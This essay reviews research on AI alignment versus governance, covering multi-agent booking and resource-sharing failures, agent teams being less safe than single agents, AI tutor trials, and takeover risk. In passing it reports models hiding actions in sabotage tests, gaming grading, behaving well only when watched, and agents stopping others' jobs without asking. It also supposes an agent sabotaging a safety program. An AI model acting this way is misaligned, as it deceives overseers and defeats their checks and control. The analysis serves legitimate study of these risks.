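*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. A directly aligned system pursues its operator's goals, regardless of how this affects others, while a socially aligned system pursues society's goals, taking into account everyone it affects.

Two examples illustrate the two kinds of failure. Ted leaves race out of the data for a CV-screening program, but the program infers race from names, addresses and colleges, and makes the biased decisions he wanted to avoid. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, finds out that it has sharply increased political polarisation, and leaves it running. An engineer could help Ted, but Mark's system already does what Mark wants, so making it follow his wishes more closely would achieve nothing.

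Obedient AI systems can harm even the people they obey. Suppose 100 patients each use an AI agent to book appointments at the same clinic, and an agent can hold a spare appointment in case the first becomes inconvenient. The spare is worth £10 to the agent's own patient, but it makes every other patient wait longer, which costs each of them 20p.

Each agent does the best it can for its own patient, so all 100 hold a spare. Each patient gains £10 from their own agent's spare but loses 99 × 20p, or £19.80, from the other agents' spares. Each patient ends up £9.80 worse off than if no agent had held a spare. A patient who told their agent to stop would give up the £10 and still lose the £19.80, so no patient has a reason to be the only one who stops.

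With n patients, a gain of g from holding a spare and a cost of c to each other patient, everyone loses if:

(n − 1) × c > g

The loss depends on how many people use the agents. With 20 patients, each would gain £10 and lose only £3.80, so a small trial would make spare appointments look like a good feature.

The clinic could solve the problem by allowing one appointment per patient or charging more than £10 for a spare. A developer could also train its agents to take account of the harm to other patients. But patients would then do better with a competitor's agent that ignored that harm, unless a rule covered every agent. Korinek and Balwit accept that part of the solution is technical, since they want norms that apply directly to AI systems as well as to the people who build and run them. Engineers can build a norm into an agent, but someone still has to choose the norm and make sure competitors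 follow it.

### Wider versions of the argument

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that AI can create structural risks by changing the situation in which people make decisions. They distinguish these from two common categories of AI risk: misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system does something nobody intended. Nuclear deterrence is one of their examples. If AI made it easier to find a country's missile submarines, that country might fear losing them and feel pressure to strike first. This could happen even if every system worked as intended, and a more reliable search system would increase the pressure.

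This is a good argument that alignment is not enough, but a weaker one for governance that assesses and monitors products. Even a regulator with excellent access to the search system could do little about the fear it caused. Reducing that fear would probably require an agreement between the countries.

Bernardi and colleagues give a more practical reason in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). Controlling what developers build becomes harder as more of them can build it, so society also needs to reduce the damage a capability does once it has spread. They describe a three-step cycle: identify the risks, work out possible responses, then carry out the responses and measure whether they worked. A society is resilient if it can keep repeating this cycle. They expect the cycle to be especially hard with AI because the technology changes fast and the path from use to harm is sometimes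 indirect.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. They also doubt that alignment can prevent much misuse, because a model often lacks the context to recognise it. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, so they would put more effort into defences such as email filters. Their point about context still seems right. Slow change looks less certain now that models can break into well-defended networks without help, since attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adapt.

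Resilience is an alternative, but hardly anyone knows how well it works. Bengio and colleagues list measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, teaching media literacy and planning responses to cyberattacks. They regard these as an extra layer of defence in case technical safeguards fail, and describe current efforts as uneven and largely untested.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over the work that made institutions depend on people. A government that no longer needed its citizens' taxes or labour, for example, would have less reason to listen to them. The paper argues that this loss of influence could end in an existential catastrophe even without a sudden leap in capabilities or an openly hostile system.

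*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a similar one for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. The assumption is questionable, because people who are losing influence may strike, protest or vote for restrictions. But if they managed to change course that way, governance would have prevented the catastrophe. The criticism is therefore a reason to think the scenario less likely, but only weak evidence that governance is unimportant.

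### When each person has their own agent

The clinic with spare appointments is invented, but researchers have tested agents in similar situations. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) presents 77 scenarios in which several people need the same limited resource. Researchers share an overnight budget for AI jobs, programmers share a queue for getting code into a release, patients share a full clinic calendar, and groups share a food order or a booking.

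Paliskara and colleagues compared a single agent that served everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent. The teams did worse in all four settings, even when their agents could send each other messages. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in the three settings with comparable figures:

| Setting and measure | One agent for everyone | One agent each | One agent each, with the best fix |
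|---|---|---|---|
| AI jobs: value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | Above the single agent in teams of 4 and 8 |
| Code release: value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic: urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 95% |

The fixes resemble rules an office might have. For the AI jobs, an extra agent with no jobs of its own directed the others and ranked the work by value. For the code release, agents received the release manager's priority order. At the clinic, the agents' instructions included a ban on sending urgent patients away with a waiting-list place or self-care advice.

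Some sensible rules did little to help. In the food orders and bookings, one person had a particular request, such as eating early because of their medication. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent a message with the request, but often hadn't read it yet. When the researchers reran cases that had failed with Opus 5, 45.5% succeeded without any change. Letting only a lead agent place the order raised this to 47.4%, while blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised it to 73.1%. Without the unchanged rerun, the lead agent might have looked like a useful fix.

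These results only partly support Korinek and Balwit. The single agent had a duty to everyone, but it also knew everyone's requests from the start. Many agents in the teams also failed by the standard of direct alignment, because they never started their own users' jobs. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen.

In the scenario with the AI jobs, agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking about four to seven times per run, while agents running Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more value in total. Better engineering cannot settle whether an agent may cancel a stranger's less important work for the good of the group, so the people who share the budget should decide.

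### Teams of agents with the same goal

Agents can also be less aligned together than individually when they all work for the same employer. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) found this across 12 tasks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) then looked for the cause and a remedy.

In one experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, which alone averages $1,080 across all 100 patients. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

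A single agent made a much safer choice than a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the single agent's program caught 59 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the team's did. The gap was about 35 points for two slightly older models and 5 points or less for the two least capable.

More capable models did not always have larger gaps. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, in a second experiment where agents built a news recommender that had to trade off misinformation against page views. A developer who tested only one agent, or tested a team on only one task, could therefore badly misjudge how a team would behave on another task.

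Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it if they did notice. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours.

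The adjustment suggests that the behaviours caused the gap but doesn't prove it, because they weren't randomly assigned. The labels may also be biased, because the AI model that labelled the behaviours from the transcripts knew how many patients each program had missed. In the news experiment, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap.

In the most reliable remedy, the project manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole program, and one coder became responsible for meeting them, with authority to change anyone's work. This brought the teams back to roughly the safety level of a single agent in the sepsis task. Group chats and reviews by other agents did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Cruise had a similar weakness after its 2023 collision, when nobody made sure the regulator knew about the dragging.

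This is some of the best evidence that organisation matters even when each agent is well aligned, though it covers only Anthropic's models. It also shows how much organisation depends on alignment. Appointing a safety lead worked because the appointed agent took the job seriously. An agent with no concern for the patients would have done the job poorly, and one that wanted the program to fail would have been well placed to sabotage it.

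### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials in education, reported in 2026, studied people instead of agents. Giving students AI tutors led to a clear gain in one trial, a small gain in another and a loss in the third.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studies schools in Tennessee, and *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) studies the University of Maryland.

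| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in junior secondary schools | Pupils behind in maths at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Tool | Guided Learning in Google's Gemini | Khan Academy exercises with an AI tutor, Khanmigo | A study assistant based on GPT-4o |
| How students used it | In half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, led by teachers | In daily remedial sessions over two school years | If they wanted to, through the course website, for one semester |
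| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 in sections of the same course |

If scores follow a bell curve, these effects would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile in Sierra Leone, the 53rd in Tennessee and the 36th in Maryland.

The pattern fits the idea that deployment matters, since the best result came from teacher-led lessons and the worst from a tool that students could choose not to use. But the trials also differed in the tool, the students' age, the subject, the measure of success and the comparison group. In Sierra Leone and Tennessee, researchers used maths results, while in Maryland they used final grades in many subjects. At 14 of the 18 Tennessee schools, students without Khanmigo used other maths software in at least some sessions, so the trial partly compared one program with another.

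Low use of Khanmigo probably explains part of the Tennessee result. Almost every pupil tried it, but the typical pupil messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Oreopoulos and Low think the gains came mainly from the extra practice, since studies of Khan Academy without an AI tutor have found similar gains.

The Maryland result is harder to believe. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant. The estimated loss across all courses was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. If the loss fell only on users, they would have lost an average of 0.29 ÷ 0.15, or about 1.9 standard deviations. That would move a student from the middle of the class to roughly the bottom 3%, which is not credible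 when about 40% of the users had only one session.

Either the assistant somehow affected students who never opened it, or chance differences between the 30 instructors account for much of the result. The result also provides little evidence about tutoring, because only two instructors ended the semester with the assistant in the mode that guides students towards an answer.

Experiments that keep the tool the same are more informative about deployment. Oreopoulos and Low describe one by Bastani and colleagues, in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 got the help they asked for and solved more practice problems, but did worse in later exams without it. A version limited to tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm.

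More restrictions are not always better, however. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment with 334 university students preparing for an exam. Those who could use an AI tutor from the start did better than those who had to read the material on their own first. Making a tutor more prominent may not help either. Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default in January 2026, and the Tennessee records show no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it.

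Local knowledge may be part of the answer. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that 7,200 students learned more when their own instructors designed AI tools for the class. The instructors chose both the tool and how to use it, so the trial cannot separate the effects of those two choices.

Deployment therefore probably explains some of the difference in results between the three tutor trials, but how much is unknown. None of the trials compared a well-aligned tutor with a badly aligned one, so they cannot show whether deployment matters more than alignment.

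Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the University of Maryland's provost asked for the trial before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students. Many institutions skip this step. Checking whether the assistant gave accurate answers would not have raised any concern about grades.

### Why alignment might have to come first

The opposing argument is that a capable misaligned system could defeat the institutions meant to control it. Governance depends on observing a system and acting on the results, so it is vulnerable to a system that behaves well only while people are watching.

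In a staged release, an early stage in which nobody comes to harm is reassuring only if the system will behave the same way with later users as it did with the first ones. A system that waited until it had access to a million computers before doing anything harmful would pass every early stage, and adding more early users would not help detect it.

Monitoring has the same weakness if the system can hide what it is doing, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes could in OpenAI's sabotage tests. Rollback works only if people can still switch the system off. An AI takeover would be the extreme case of a mistake nobody can correct, so Collingridge's advice to learn from errors and undo them would be useless after one.

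On this view, technical alignment comes first because aligning the most capable systems would give people time to fix bad welfare models and badly chosen tutors, perhaps with the systems' help. Without that alignment, people may not get the chance to fix anything, even with good institutions.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, warned in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Three years is a short time for regulators, as California's slow rewriting of its driverless car rules showed.

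Christiano's warning is based on judgement rather than data, and experts have a poor record of forecasting what will happen in society. But nobody can collect data on how often AI takes over, so it isn't sensible to wait for better evidence. Even a one-in-a-hundred risk would be a good reason to worry.

Supporters of governance can reply that an alignment method protects people only if developers use it. A company has to decide how much evidence of alignment it needs before it deploys a model, and competitors and investors put pressure on that decision. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are already debating this question about their strongest internal models. An outside body with the power to require better evidence could slow a company down while researchers looked for a solution, though it would have to act before a system was capable enough to resist.

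Hsu and Arnesen found that six current models behaved worse in tests than in real use. This is weak reassurance about more capable systems, which may be better at recognising a test and may have more to gain from passing it.

The reply is also limited because a regulator that can block a misaligned model still needs a way to recognise one, which has to come from technical research. Without a reliable test, the regulator could only block every model above some level of capability, which would give up large benefits if most of them were safe.

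### Harm, necessity and money

The claim that governance failures cause as much expected harm as misalignment is the hardest to support. If an AI takeover had a 1% chance of happening and would kill 8 billion people, the expected toll would be 80 million deaths, far more harm than all the welfare, hiring and tutoring failures have caused so far. Governance failures involving obedient systems could match this only if they could also end in catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues argue that they could, and a nuclear war of the kind Zwetsloot and Dafoe worry about might come close. Nobody has a reliable estimate of any of these probabilities, so the arguments don't establish whether the expected harms are equal.

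It is also unclear how to divide the harm between alignment and governance. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company builds a dangerously misaligned system, and a 50% chance that nobody would stop it in time. The chance of disaster is 20% × 50%, or 10%. Halving either number would halve the risk, so it makes no sense to blame part of the 10% on alignment and the rest on governance.

The arguments show that governance and technical alignment are both necessary. Robodebt caused enormous harm with simple arithmetic, and alignment research would not have helped its victims. The patients with obedient booking agents needed a rule. But impact assessments and permits can't make a system pursue the right goals, and a company that couldn't make its models do so would have nothing safe to deploy. Although both are necessary, the arguments don't establish which should take priority.

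Whether improving alignment makes governance more valuable, and vice versa, depends on the harm. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic system has an 80% chance of working as doctors intend, and the hospital has a 50% chance of using it well. Patients benefit only if both happen, which has a 40% chance if the two are independent. Raising the hospital's chance of using the system well to 60% would raise the chance that patients benefit by 8 percentage points. If the system were certain to work, the same improvement would add 10 points. In this case alignment and governance are complements, because improving either one helps more when the other is better.

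Governance and technical alignment are substitutes when one acts as a backup for the other. In the example of the dangerous system, reducing the chance of misalignment from 20% to 10% lowers the risk of disaster by 5 percentage points if institutions miss half of misaligned systems. It lowers the risk by only 1 point if they miss a tenth, because they would have caught most of those systems anyway.

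This calculation assumes that institutions are equally likely to catch any dangerous system. People who put alignment first reject that assumption. If a very capable system could deceive or overpower every institution, the chance that nobody stopped it would be close to 100%, however much governments spent on monitoring it. Better governance could then reduce the risk only by preventing companies from building or running the system.

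These arguments do not establish whether extra money should go to governance or technical alignment. That depends on who is spending it and on how much it would achieve in each, which the sources do not estimate. A welfare office cannot do useful alignment research, but it can afford to test a fraud model on a few hundred old cases. A university can run a trial before it buys an AI tutor for everyone. Organisations like these should almost always spend the money on governance.

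A frontier developer or a large charity has to choose which work to fund. If Christiano is right about the next three years, alignment research and the ability to halt dangerous models deserve most of the money, and studies of slow social change can wait. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will change society over decades, institutions that can detect and correct mistakes are a better investment than Christiano's forecast would suggest. A funder who cannot tell which forecast is right could pay for work that is useful under both, such as better tests of whether a model behaves differently when it is not being watched. Researchers would have to invent those tests, and someone with authority over developers would have to require their use before a new model is deployed.
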